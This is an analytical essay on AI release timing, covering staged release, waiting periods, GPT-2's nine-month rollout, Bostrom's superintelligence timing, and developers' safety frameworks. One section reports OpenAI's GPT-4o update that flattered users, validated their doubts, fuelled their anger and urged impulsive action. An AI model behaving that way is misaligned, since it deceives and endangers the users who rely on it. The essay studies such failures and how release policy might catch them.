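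Now suppose the developer admits 1% of users in the first period and everyone after that. In the first period the benefit is 0.1 units instead of 10, and a fault, if there is one, does 2 units of harm instead of 200. Let *d* be the chance that the first stage reveals a fault that exists. If the first stage reveals a fault, the developer spends one more period repairing the model, with no benefit during that period.

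| What happens | Chance | Benefit | Harm | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is no fault | 0.9 | 0.1 + 90 = 90.1 | 0 | 90.1 |
| There is a fault and the first stage reveals it | 0.1 × *d* | 0.1 + 80 = 80.1 | 2 | 78.1 |
| There is a fault and the first stage misses it | 0.1 × (1 − *d*) | 0.1 + 90 = 90.1 | 2 + 200 = 202 | −111.9 |

To get the expected value, multiply each net value by its chance and add the results:

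81.09 + 7.81*d* − 11.19(1 − *d*) = 69.9 + 19*d*

Staging is better than releasing at once if 69.9 + 19*d* is more than 80, so *d* must exceed 10.1 ÷ 19, or about 0.53. The first stage reduces the expected value by 10.1 units, because users miss 9.9 units of benefit by waiting and the first users face 0.2 units of expected harm. Certain detection would add 19 units, which is 10% of the difference between the 200 units of harm avoided and the 10 units lost during the repair.

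A first stage with a 50% chance of catching the fault therefore falls just short of the threshold. If the fault appears once in a million conversations, the first stage needs about 760,000 conversations to reach the threshold, even if someone recognises the fault the first time it appears.

The result depends heavily on the numbers. If the chance of a fault is 5% instead of 10%, staging isn't worthwhile even when the first stage is certain to find it. If the fault would cause a loss of 1,000 units, *d* need only exceed 0.11. If instead the first stage lasts a tenth of a period and reveals just as much, the threshold falls to about 0.06. The best candidates for staging are models that could do very serious damage, with a first stage short enough that users lose little by waiting.

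The example also assumes that a fault causes its full harm once it reaches everyone. In practice, a developer may spot the fault and withdraw the model after a few days. The faster it can do that, the less it gains by releasing in stages.

### The GPT-4o update

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 for flattering users shows how a first stage can fail. The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the failure happened.

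OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Its early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user ratings tend to favour agreeable answers.

Before launch, the update went through four kinds of review. The automated tests of quality and behaviour generally looked good, but none of those that OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. The safety tests mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. Some of the expert testers who talked to the model reported that it "felt" slightly off. In an A/B test with a small number of users, those who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' doubts and launched the update, which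 it later described as the wrong call.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began a full rollback to the old version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

*d* is the chance that the developer recognises the fault, so it depends on what the developer measures and not only, as the worked example might suggest, on how many users the first stage includes. OpenAI's A/B test probably included plenty of users, and the flattery was so widespread that even a small group must have met it many times. But OpenAI was measuring approval, which flattery increases. The test was arguably worse than useless, because it gave the company a reason to overrule the testers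 who had noticed something. Without it, their doubts might have been enough to stop the launch.

A longer test of the same kind might not have helped, because OpenAI needed to measure something different. It concluded that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with the model change over time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already included a rule against sycophancy. A developer is unlikely to learn from a first stage whether its model breaks a rule if it doesn't check for that.

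OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results look good. These changes address what went wrong. It also planned to sometimes include an "alpha" phase in which volunteers give direct feedback. Their comments should be more informative than thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, though volunteers may like flattery as much as other users do.

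Wide use exposed in two days a fault that the small test had missed, and OpenAI reversed the release within a week. That is a fair argument for fast releases when the fault is of this kind. But restoring the old model would not necessarily undo the consequences for a user who had followed reckless advice that weekend.

### Iterative deployment

OpenAI calls learning from release "iterative deployment". OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* links this approach to a change in the company's view of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all mental tasks as well as people. The company once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden leap, in which case developers could only practise for it by treating weak models as if they were dangerous. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and it thinks the way to make each one safe is to learn from the one before.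 On this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Releasing models is supposed to teach the developer about misuse, give society time to adapt and spread the benefits of AI.

The steps in iterative deployment are successive models, and each may go to everyone at once. Ability therefore increases in stages, whereas in the worked example the number of users does. OpenAI might also restrict access if a model's risks became unacceptable, by limiting the model to trusted users or by releasing tools the AI had developed but not the AI itself.

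*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) quotes an interview in which Sam Altman said that the only way to deal with the risks of AI was to "ship product and learn".

Critics reply that releasing in stages turns the public into test subjects. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from AI, called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public" and said no other industry would be allowed to do it (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). His claim about other industries goes too far. Guerreiro and colleagues note that more than 50 financial regulators have adopted "sandboxes", schemes in which firms try new products on a limited number of customers, and that the United States and Germany run similar programmes for self-driving cars. But a public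 authority sets the terms of those schemes, whereas OpenAI set its own. OpenAI also did not announce the GPT-4o update to users in advance, because it expected them to find the change subtle.

The criticism is strongest against releasing a model to everyone and seeing what happens, and much weaker against a small first stage of informed volunteers, provided that the people around them are not also at risk. A developer that takes the criticism seriously has a reason to increase the number of users in stages, as well as the model's abilities.

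Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, described a separate problem to Nolan. Iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and each one changes little, because experience with one system may not carry over to a very different one. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, worried about the burden of proof in OpenAI's account. He thought it treated concerns as alarmist, and that the company would "just keep shipping", unless there was overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

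OpenAI's stated position has since become more cautious. In July 2026 it still argued that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, but it concluded that limited, monitored use should come first. In November it described three stages (research, use by its own staff, and external release), with a safety review before each move to the next. It acknowledged that these requirements slow its releases.

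### Three economic models

Economists have studied the broader question of how fast a society should adopt a technology that might turn out to be harmful. Three models lead to different answers, mostly because they are based on different assumptions about how people learn of the harm.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy of many sectors that can each switch from an old technology to a new one. The new technology improves faster but may lead to a disaster, after which some sectors will be unable to switch back. A planner acting for society as a whole lowers the estimated chance of disaster with each year that passes without one. With the paper's figures, the estimate starts at 20% and falls to about 8% after 20 years.

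A sector should switch to the new technology when its extra output today exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck with it. That loss is the chance of a disaster arriving at any moment, multiplied by the chance of being unable to switch back, multiplied by the value of the lost output and continuing damage. Sectors where the damage would be small switch first, and adoption speeds up as confidence grows. In one example, full adoption takes about 40 years, or almost 60 if the new technology improves faster. Faster improvement slows adoption because a more powerful technology does more damage in a disaster, while a short delay gives up little compared with the huge benefits still to come.

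These results depend on the assumptions that adoption may be irreversible and that the planner learns as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend the second assumption by arguing that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, though they accept that early use might speed up learning. Their model supports limiting exposure while the danger is unknown. It doesn't support the claim that a small group of users will reveal the danger, because the planner in the model learns nothing from use.

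Gans reverses the assumption about learning. The planner in his model chooses what share of people adopt AI in the first of two periods, and the chance of discovering a harm equals that share. If 10% adopt, there is a 10% chance that an existing harm comes to light. Suppose each adoption brings a benefit of 1 and, if AI is harmful, a harm of 3, and the second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first. Without learning, the planner should adopt only if the chance that AI is harmful is below a third. If the planner can learn from use and reverse course, full adoption in the first period is worth 1.9 − 3.9*p*, where *p* is the chance of harm, so it pays up to a chance of about 49%. (The January 2024 draft has a sign error in the general formula. These figures come from the expected values in its proof.)

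In this case, a planner who thinks AI is 45% likely to be harmful should still adopt it everywhere at once and drop it if the harm appears. A cautious first stage is never best, because the chance of learning whether AI is harmful rises only in proportion to how widely it is used.

Gans then varies both assumptions and compares each result with what the planner would do if no learning were possible:

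| How the planner learns | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| From use | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down, pessimists may speed up |
| In the laboratory, over time | No change | Optimists slow down, pessimists do not change |

An optimist here is a planner who would adopt AI without learning anything more. Partial adoption can be the best choice when planners learn from AI's use and cannot reverse its adoption. With the same numbers, a planner who puts the chance of harm at 30% should start with about 59% of users instead of all of them, and one who puts it at 35% should start with about 46% instead of none.

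The model by Guerreiro and colleagues comes closest to how AI developers stage releases. A developer can first sell its product to a limited group, then either release it to everyone or withdraw it. The chance of learning something rises steeply with the first few testers, then flattens out. When the expected harm to others is small, the developer should skip the test and release to everyone. When the expected harm is large, a limited test is worthwhile, and the best group size depends on how the value of the information compares with the harm of exposing one more person. If a release can't be reversed, the test has no value in the model, because nobody can act on the result.

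Guerreiro and colleagues also show why the developer's choice won't be the best one for society. The developer bears only part of the harm to others, and they assume that it is more optimistic than society about the risks. So it tests on more people than it should and releases some products that it ought to withdraw. Making developers pay for the harm doesn't fully solve this, because an optimistic developer expects to pay little. They propose that a regulator decide whether a product needs a test, and then use the results to decide whether it may go on general sale.

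Gans's results differ from those of Guerreiro and colleagues because the two models make different assumptions about how likely a small group of users is to reveal a fault, which is *d* in the worked example. If 1% of users have a 1% chance of revealing a fault, as in Gans's model, staging is worth 70.1 and releasing at once is worth 80. Staging can be worth more than releasing at once if small groups are much more likely to reveal faults than their size suggests. With one plausible setting of the curve that Guerreiro and colleagues use, 1% of users have a 63% chance of revealing the fault, and staging is worth 81.9.

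## Elapsed time: what waiting achieves

The simplest release condition is a date. A developer can announce that it will open a model to everyone 30 days after a preview begins, and anyone can check whether it did. But a model left on a server for six months is as dangerous at the end as it was at the start. Waiting helps only if somebody uses the time, perhaps to repair the model, build a filter or watch what the first users do.

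Fixed waits are common. Security researchers often give a software maker 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing it, and a United States executive order of June 2026 proposed giving officials up to 30 days with a new model before its release. Each waiting period is a guess about how long a particular piece of work takes.

### The best length for a wait

Suppose that a model would have a probability *r*₀ of causing a loss *L* if its developer released it today. During the wait, people do work that makes the loss less likely, so that after *t* months the probability has fallen to *r*₀·e^(−*kt*). The number *k* measures how fast the work goes. At *k* = 0.5, for example, the risk falls by about 39% a month. Each month of delay costs *b*, the benefit that users go without. The expected cost of waiting *t* months is then

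*C*(*t*) = *b*·*t* + *r*₀·*L*·e^(−*kt*)

The cost of delay, *b*·*t*, rises every month, while the expected loss shrinks. Waiting pays for as long as the work removes expected loss faster than the delay adds cost. The work removes expected loss at a rate of *k*·*r*₀·*L*·e^(−*kt*) a month, so the best moment to release is when that rate has dropped to *b*. Solving for *t* gives

*t*\* = (1/*k*)·ln(*k*·*r*₀·*L*/*b*)

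where ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose a release carries a 5% risk of losing 1,000 units, work reduces that risk at a continuous rate of 0.5 a month, and each month of delay costs 5 units. At the start, the work removes 0.5 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 25 units of expected loss a month, five times the cost of the delay. The best wait is 2 × ln 5, or about 3.2 months. By then the risk is 1%, and the total expected cost is 26 units, compared with 50 for releasing at once. Waiting six months would cost about 32 units, and waiting more than about ten months would be worse than not waiting.

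The answer depends heavily on *k*. With the other numbers unchanged, it comes out as follows.

| Speed of work (*k*) | Fall in risk each month | Best wait | Risk at release | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | 5% | 50 |
| 0.1 | 10% | None | 5% | 50 |
| 0.2 | 18% | 3.5 months | 2.5% | 42 |
| 0.5 | 39% | 3.2 months | 1% | 26 |
| 1 | 63% | 2.3 months | 0.5% | 17 |
| 2 | 86% | 1.5 months | 0.25% | 10 |

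If no work lowers the risk, waiting is worthless, however dangerous the model is. The developer should either release the model now or, if the expected loss exceeds the model's total benefit, never release it. Slow work may not justify a wait either, because the benefits lost to the delay can exceed the reduction in expected loss. A developer gains far more by speeding up the work than by fine-tuning the release date. Raising *k* from 0.2 to 1 lets it release the model more than a month sooner with a fifth of the risk.

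The best wait grows slowly with the size of the loss. If the loss were ten times as large, the best wait would grow from 3.2 months to 7.8, because each month of work removes the same share of the remaining risk. The cost of delay, *b*, has a similarly weak effect. A developer in a race may set *b* higher because it counts the customers it could lose, unless a law makes its rivals wait too.

Nobody knows *r*₀ or *k* for a real model with any precision, so the formula can't set an actual release date. It is more useful for checking a proposed delay. A developer that announces a three-month wait should be able to name the work that will fill it and explain why that work takes about three months, and if it can't, *k* is probably close to zero.

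### Conversations matter more than days

Much of the work in a limited preview is watching people use the model, and the evidence grows with the number of conversations. If a fault appears in a fraction *f* of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* conversations is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. The earlier odds for a one-in-a-million fault come from this formula. A fault that appears once in 100,000 conversations is ten times as common, so it takes a tenth as many conversations to reach the same odds. The chance of seeing it is about 10% after 10,000 conversations and 95% after 300,000.

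Two developers could both follow a 30-day waiting rule and gather very different amounts of evidence. One admits a few dozen firms to its preview, which together hold about 330 conversations a day. The other admits enough people for 10,000 a day. The smaller preview would have to run for almost two and a half years to gather as much evidence as the larger one does in 30 days.

A preview in which nothing goes wrong is also weaker evidence than it seems. A statistical rule of thumb, the "rule of three", says that after *n* trials without a failure, one can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/*n*. After 10,000 clean conversations, a fault could still occur once in 3,300. If the model then held ten million conversations a day, that rate would produce 3,000 failures daily. After 300,000 clean conversations, the limit is 100 a day.

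Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that someone recognises the fault whenever it occurs and that the conversations are varied. If monitoring catches only one faulty conversation in five, the developer needs 1.5 million conversations instead of 300,000. And fifty companies that all use the model to check invoices could hold 300,000 conversations without triggering the fault.

Some dangers take time to appear. One-off chats, however many there are, cannot show what happens to a person who confides in a chatbot every evening for three months, and attackers need weeks to find ways around a safeguard and share them. A sensible release condition would therefore require both a minimum number of reviewed conversations and a minimum period, each chosen to suit the faults it is meant to catch.

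### GPT-2: four sizes in nine months

OpenAI ran the first deliberate test of waiting between the stages of an AI release with GPT-2. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), posted on 14 February, introduced the model, which had learned to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could continue almost any opening in fluent English, though it often needed a few tries and sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others and mass-produce abusive posts and phishing messages.

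OpenAI published a paper and the smallest version of the model but withheld the larger versions, the training code and the data. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure it was right. The company knew that other groups could reproduce the model, but it expected few to do so at first and hoped researchers would use the time to debate what they should publish. OpenAI gave no timetable for releasing the larger versions and promised only to discuss its strategy publicly again in six months.

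OpenAI announced the staged release plan in May, when it also released the next larger model. Solaiman and colleagues give the final parameter counts, which differ slightly from the 117, 345 and 762 million that OpenAI first reported for the three smaller models.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | What OpenAI published alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | A technical paper and code for producing text |
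| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample text from all four sizes, part of the training data and a simple detector of GPT-2's text |
| August | 774 million | 50% | A report on the first six months and a model contract for sharing with researchers |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A stronger detector and an updated report |

Between these dates, OpenAI shared the larger versions privately with four research groups. Cornell University studied how readily people believe machine-written disinformation. A centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at what extremists could do with the model. The University of Oregon worked on ways to measure its biases, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could still detect the model's text after the model had been trained further.

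The contract that Solaiman and colleagues reproduce required partners to report every four weeks and to show OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. Each agreement took a long time to negotiate, and the team concluded that no standard approach to sharing would suit everyone. It also noted that every extra partner makes a leak more likely, which limits the method.

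In May, OpenAI listed the factors behind its decision to release the 355-million version:

- how easily different users could get coherent text from each size of model
- how much a person had to help in producing the text
- how likely other groups were to reproduce and publish such a model, and how soon
- evidence of how people were using the model, and experts' inferences about uses nobody could observe
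- demonstrations of possible misuse, such as a generator of product reviews
- how much demand there was for beneficial uses
- advice from experts and other interested people

These are sensible things to consider, and the passage of time is not among them. But OpenAI set no threshold for any of them, so outsiders could not tell which finding would have delayed the next model. It came slightly closer to a release condition in August, when it published the promised review and said it planned to release the full model "in a few months" unless a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version changed its mind. It did not say how bad the findings would have to be. The four versions came out three months apart, as they would have on a fixed schedule.

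### What OpenAI found

The result that OpenAI used most directly came from Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of Politiwatch. They had each of the three larger models write news stories from the opening sentence of a real *New York Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. For each model, 200 people read one story apiece and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the ratings into a credibility score out of 10. The 355-million model scored 6.07, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91.

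The gap between the two largest models was not statistically significant, and OpenAI wrote that such a small increase made it more inclined to release the full model. That inference is shaky, because Kreps and McCain expected the gap to become significant with more respondents. The full model also produced more stories that readers found completely credible, 19 out of 200 compared with 14, and someone spreading disinformation would use only the best stories.

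More generally, a developer that judges each stage only by its difference from the last could justify releasing almost any model by making the steps small enough. Small differences can add up. Between the 355-million model and the full one, the score rose by 0.84, a significant increase. The developer should therefore also compare each new stage with what the public had at the beginning.

The detection results were worse. In August, OpenAI estimated that a detector in real use would need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time. By November, its best detector was right about 95% of the time on text from the full model. Suppose a website receives a million posts written by people and a thousand written by a machine. A detector that is 95% accurate on both flags 950 of the machine's posts and 50,000 of the people's, so only about 2% of its alarms are correct. At 99.9% accuracy, half are correct,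 and at 99.99%, about nine in ten. OpenAI accepted that 95% was too low for a detector to work alone. It released the model and recommended combining detectors with human judgement, public education and metadata (information about the account behind a message).

Studying the small versions did not prepare anyone very well for the large one. A detector that Solaiman and colleagues trained on text from the smallest model was about 79% accurate on text from the largest, while a detector trained on the largest model's own text was 96% accurate. In May, OpenAI had published sample text from all four models, about 250,000 pieces for each model and setting, so outside researchers could build detectors for models they couldn't yet run. This was perhaps the best idea in the staged release, since the samples helped defenders much more than attackers.

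The Middlebury researchers gave OpenAI another reason for caution. They trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist texts, and it soon wrote passages that mostly matched each ideology. An existing detector recognised a much smaller share of these passages than of ordinary GPT-2 text. But it rarely mistook human writing for a machine's, so even a few flagged passages from one account would be reasonable grounds for suspicion.

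OpenAI also reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its staff had watched public forums, including some with a history of spreading disinformation, and saw people discuss using the model for spam and phishing but found no one writing the code to do it. Solaiman and colleagues add that this discussion had declined by mid-May, that most of it seemed to be prompted by press coverage, and that the people involved knew little about machine learning. Watching public forums gives decent evidence about amateurs but poor evidence about state-backed groups, which do not plan in public, and the team knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

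### Howard's case for releasing at once

The day after the first announcement, Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, worked out what OpenAI's decision would achieve. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) sets out the argument for release, which he thought had received little careful attention.

He started with the cost of copying the model. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters as its predecessor, which had taken a month to train on eight graphics chips, so he assumed that training it in a month would need 80 chips. Renting ten servers with eight chips each would cost about $50,000 for the month, and trial and error might double that to $100,000. Someone willing to wait ten months could buy eight chips and do the job for around $20,000.

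Withholding the model would therefore give everyone a couple of months to prepare before another group reproduced it, which Howard welcomed. It would also keep the model from people who couldn't spend $100,000, and he thought these were the wrong people to exclude. He considered the most serious threat to be a foreign power trying to swing an election, and a foreign power could easily afford the training. The people it targeted would need the same tools to identify the disinformation and counter it, and without access to the model they would struggle to understand what it could do.

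Howard did not claim that this settled whether OpenAI should have released the model, writing, "Frankly, I don't know." Release would bring malicious use sooner, while withholding the model would leave people with fewer defences and less understanding.

He was right about how easily others could copy the model. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated it, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. But his estimate left out the possibility that people who could copy the model would choose not to publish their copies. Solaiman and colleagues describe how Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish his replica but changed his mind after talking with other researchers. Partly because of such restraint, the public had no model of similar size until a group from Brown University published one in August. The wait was about six months,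 longer than it would have been if the cost of training had been the only obstacle.

Howard's argument about defence has held up less well, at least for detection. Vanya Cohen, one of the people behind the Brown replica, agreed with him. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Cohen argued that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because large language models were the best tools for identifying their own text. But OpenAI's strongest detector was built on RoBERTa, a separate model designed to analyse text rather than write it, and it beat detectors of the same size built on GPT-2. Defenders therefore needed samples of GPT-2's ordinary output to detect it, but not the model's weights.

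The objection is stronger for versions that someone has trained further, like Middlebury's. Defenders have to generate their own samples from those versions, which requires the weights. OpenAI's partners had access to the larger models, but most other researchers did not.

### Whether the nine months changed anything

Delaying the full release of GPT-2 past February probably prevented little harm, because there was little to prevent. For more than two months after the Brown group published its replica, anyone could download a model much like the full GPT-2, and OpenAI still found no strong evidence of misuse, though it couldn't watch the most capable attackers.

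The final three months are the hardest to defend as a safety measure. By November, other developers had released language models larger than GPT-2. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, explaining that it wanted to give the research community a test case of a complete staged release.

In terms of the formula, the risk was low and the work did not lower it much. Detectors never came near the accuracy that OpenAI thought necessary, and most of the useful studies were short. Kreps and McCain's survey, for example, needed 600 readers and could have been done in weeks. But *b* was also low, so the long wait did little harm, even if a shorter one would have achieved as much. Nobody's business depended on the largest GPT-2, and the smaller versions already let people build programs that completed computer code or corrected grammar.

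The formula leaves out the value of practice, which was OpenAI's own justification. Jack Clark, then its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research and somebody had to create them. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI called the release a useful experiment. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought staging had not been particularly useful for a model so easy to replicate, but might set a precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, applauded the intention but questioned the fanfare.

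Some groups imitated OpenAI in the months that followed. Etzioni's institute released its own text generator, Grover, in stages. Hugging Face held back some of its language models, and AI21 Labs published only a version of its model about as large as those already public. These choices can't all be attributed to OpenAI, but several of the groups had discussed the question of release with it.

Developers who publish weights did not keep copying GPT-2's staged release. Casper and colleagues found that the documents for ten popular open-weight families of 2025 do not mention staging. OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, through an API and kept the weights. A company that can close a user's account has less reason to release a weaker model first and wait three months. The GPT-2 experiment left developers with the term "staged release" and the habit of giving outside researchers early access,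 and both have proved useful for models whose weights nobody can download.

### Bostrom's answer for the most powerful systems

In 2019, the worst outcome OpenAI worried about was a flood of fake text. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) examines the same trade-off with much higher stakes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He asks when people should launch an AI far more capable than any human, if a failed launch would kill everybody and a successful one would cure diseases and ageing.

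He begins with a choice between launching immediately and never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If a successful launch cut the death rate at every age to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if (1 − *p*) × 1,400 is more than 40, where *p* is the chance of catastrophe. That holds for any *p* below about 97%.

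When Bostrom allows for a delay, in which safety work lowers the risk, the best wait in years is

*t*\* = (1/*r*)·ln(*p*₀·(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁))

Here *p*₀ is the risk of launching today and *r* is the speed of safety work. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are *m*₀ and *m*₁. This has the same form as the formula for an ordinary release. The main cost of delay is that people die while they wait. The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the results for a range of risks, some of which are:

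| Fall in risk each year | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 99% | 6 months | 9.5 months | 12 months |

The top row is alarming because an immediate launch is best in Bostrom's calculation when safety work is very slow, even at a 50% risk of killing everyone. But this result depends heavily on the assumptions. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before it, the best wait in the same case becomes 29 years. If life after a successful launch would also be twice as good, the best wait drops back to zero. The same changes barely affect the results for fast safety work. At a 20% risk that falls by 90% a year, the best wait stays between 1.1 and 1.3 years. The paper is therefore a much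 better guide to a short, productive pause than to whether to launch despite the risk when safety work has stalled.

Critics have focused on the gamble. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom counts only people who are alive now, although many people care about future generations. He doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also notes that Bostrom's paper does not mention consent, and argues that nobody should take such a step unless a solid majority of the world's population agrees. Bostrom says he is setting future people aside and not recommending any particular policy, but Häggström calls this a "deniability clause" that lets a reckless conclusion circulate without anyone having to defend it.

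A commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that counting life-years leaves out much of what people value, such as wanting the world not to end. Bostrom replied that he would not argue that his stance was correct, but thought it worth examining because it might be part of a more plausible view. Another commenter argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's survival on any slim chance of immortality. Someone else defended the focus on people now alive, because most people seem to care far more about their living relatives than about distant descendants.

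The defence has some force, but it doesn't justify the 97% figure. Bostrom notes that the risk can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, the calculation would favour a launch that was certain to kill 96% of people and give the rest 1,400 years, because it counts only average life-years, which would rise from 40 to 56, and ignores who loses their life for that gain. Hardly anyone would accept such a launch, including people who care only about those now alive.

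### A pause between building and deploying

Bostrom's more useful conclusion is that a delay achieves more once the system exists. Before then, safety researchers have to work with theories and weaker models. Afterwards, they can examine the system itself, test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to speed up their own work. Bostrom calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall". The burst fades because the easiest improvements come first.

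To put numbers on this, he assumes that safety work lowers the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after the system exists, 25% for the next year, 5% or 10% for the following five years, and 2% after that. If the system exists today and the rate for the five-year period is 5%, the best pause is zero at a starting risk of 1%, 3.6 months at 5%, 1.3 years at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years at 80% or more.

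These pauses of 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years end exactly where Bostrom assumed progress would slow, after successive phases of 0.3, 1 and 5 years. Nobody has measured how long the productive periods would last, so the lengths are not predictions. The reasoning is still sound, and it also applies to ordinary models. A developer should keep waiting while the work is going fast and stop waiting when it slows, unless the remaining risk is still very high.

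Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, building the system sooner is worthwhile because the productive pause then starts earlier. This case for speed is open to the same objections as the gamble, because Bostrom treats each year before the system exists mainly as a year in which people die.

He also lists ways a pause can backfire. If it comes too early, it achieves nothing, and people may refuse to pause again when it would help. Work may move to less careful developers or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms may keep improving during the pause, leading to a sudden jump when it ends. He finds a pause relatively attractive when a leading developer chooses to use some of its lead over rivals for it, since the pause ends by itself once a rival catches up. He judges that any such lead is now a few months at most.

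All these calculations fix the length of the pause in advance. Bostrom drops that assumption in a further model, in which the developer does not know whether the initial risk is 1%, 99% or one of five values in between, and treats them all as equally likely. The developer tests the system each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% chance of causing catastrophe fails the test 30% of the time, and riskier systems fail more often. These crude tests can distinguish a terrible system from a tolerable one, but hardly a risk of 10% from one of 20%.

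Even so, the developer does better with the tests than with the best fixed date, because it can launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. A fixed date delays a safe system unnecessarily and releases a dangerous one too early. Bostrom adds that the tests help only if the people in charge are willing to let the results change their decision.

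## Safety standards: releasing when tests are passed

A developer can release a model once tests show that it is safe enough, rather than on a set date. Anthropic and OpenAI published rules of this kind in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. In 2026 OpenAI had to apply its rules to a model at the highest level of danger they define.

### From a test score to a launch

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous ability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research itself. OpenAI defined two capability thresholds for each, High and Critical. In hacking, a model reaches High if, for example, it can attack reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish. It reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and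 carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal.

OpenAI requires strong safeguards before it releases a model that reaches its High capability level. For a model that reaches Critical, it requires them during development, because one that can break into well-defended systems is dangerous even inside the company.

OpenAI goes from test to launch in six steps:

1. Staff test the model for each ability. They use a version that refuses almost nothing and give it the best available tools, since a determined attacker would also look for ways around refusals.
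2. They compare the scores with marks they set in advance. A high score can lead to slower checks, such as laboratory studies or tests by outside experts.
3. If the model seems to have crossed a threshold, they list the ways it could cause severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They choose safeguards against each and decide how well these have to work.
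4. They test the safeguards and report how much risk remains.
5. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from several departments, judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It recommends that the company release the model, test further or strengthen the safeguards.
6. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation.

A developer also needs a margin for error, because a test shows only the abilities that testers managed to bring out. Users often bring out more later, so OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound. Suppose a model needs stronger safeguards once it can score 80 on a hacking test. Suppose also that users typically add 10 points in the months after release by finding better tools for the model, and that further training adds 5 points a month. A developer that tests every two months should require the stronger safeguards from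 a score of 60.

When tests are inconclusive, the developer can assume the model is over the danger threshold. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Anthropic did the same in May 2025, when it gave Claude Opus 4 stricter protections against weapons misuse. Poor tests make launching harder when a developer has to rule danger out, but easier when it only has to act on proof of danger. The drawback of assuming danger is that some harmless models end up with filters that block legitimate work.

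### Who decides

Under all three companies' rules, insiders decide whether to release a model. At OpenAI, a board committee oversees the leadership's decision, and employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendations.

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gave the release decision to the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to inform the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause even if its rivals did not, which weakened the policy as a release condition.

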